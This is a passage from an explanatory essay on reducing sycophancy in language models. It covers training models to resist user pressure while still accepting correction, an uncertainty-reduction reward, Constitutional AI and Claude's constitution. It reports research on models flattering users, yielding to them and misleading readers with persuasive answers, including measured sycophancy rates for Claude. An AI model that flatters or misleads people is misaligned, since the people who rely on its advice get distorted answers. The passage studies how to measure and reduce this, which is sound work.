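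The researchers then trained the model to hold firm. On a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often after reading the note. This trade-off did not appear on questions about little-known people and things, where the model gave in 41.9 points less often and corrected its mistakes 9.6 points more often. But when the researchers trained four models both to hold firm and to correct mistakes, the two skills did not both improve in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

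A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test of yielding, so developers also need to measure whether models accept correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that interventions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept claims from sources described as reliable. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models). In Ma and colleagues' models, yielding and correction used many of the same internal components, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

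Some of the overcorrection may depend on how the tests limit replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it worse at correcting itself, and that how much worse depended on how much the model could write before answering. When a model can reason before it answers, even an "are you sure?" that adds no information can prompt it to find a real mistake.

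Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, reward the reasoning itself. Their method rewards a correct final answer and also gives each reasoning step a reward for reducing uncertainty:

$$r_{\text{step}}=H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the possible answers, a measure of uncertainty. If a model gives two answers equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. If a step raises the probability of one answer to 90%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and the reward for that step is about 0.53. A step towards a wrong answer can also reduce entropy, so the reward for a correct final answer is essential. Beigi and colleagues report gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% across the two kinds of sycophancy they studied. Because the method rewards accuracy rather than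 disagreement, it doesn't encourage the model to contradict a user who is right. But it can be used only where somebody knows the correct answer.

These experiments scored the accuracy of answers but not their tone. A model could pass all of them and still respond coldly to a woman nervous about her bakery. To test for coldness, people would need to rate the tone of equally accurate corrections from before and after training.

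### Training against a written standard

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and train it to meet that description. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles, and developers use its choices instead of human ratings to train the reward model. Whether an answer pleases the user then affects its reward only as far as the principles allow.

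In January 2026 Anthropic published a new document, *Claude's constitution*, written mainly for its Claude models to read. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest", to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to rely on Claude when this isn't in their genuine interest. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has stopped asking friends for advice might regret it. Claude therefore has to estimate which kinds of reliance each person would endorse, which makes the standard unusually close to considered judgement.

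Of the methods here, this one is the most like an internal standard in people, such as the professional norm that makes an accountant check the rent. Anthropic also hopes that the model will understand the reasons for the standard. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that explaining its intentions makes good values more likely to develop during training, though it warns that Claude won't always live up to the text. But an accountant may feel uneasy just thinking about skipping the check, whereas a reward model's score is behaviourist in Byrnes's sense.

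Just giving a model the standard doesn't seem to be enough. *SWAY* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to its prompts, which had little effect on most models and made some more sycophantic. Claude models were among those that improved most, but they still gave the user's view some undue weight. This doesn't show that the constitution fails, because the instruction was one blunt sentence in a prompt and the constitution is a long text used in training.

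A written standard has the same weaknesses as the other methods if nobody supplies the facts. A model that applies it to the bakery conversation without knowing the real rent may approve of the praise. If the model judges whether the woman would endorse the advice, it may imagine her future incorrectly, and a persuasive answer could mislead it, as Wen and colleagues' models misled their readers.

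Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where answers are hard to check and people may care a lot about the answer. Because these figures cover only Claude, they don't show how much the constitution contributed.

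The classifier looked for frankness, willingness to push back, firmness under challenge, and praise in proportion to merit. Someone who objected to everything would do well on at least two of these. To find out how many of the other 91% of conversations contained good advice, Anthropic would also have to count the times Claude held its ground when the user was right.
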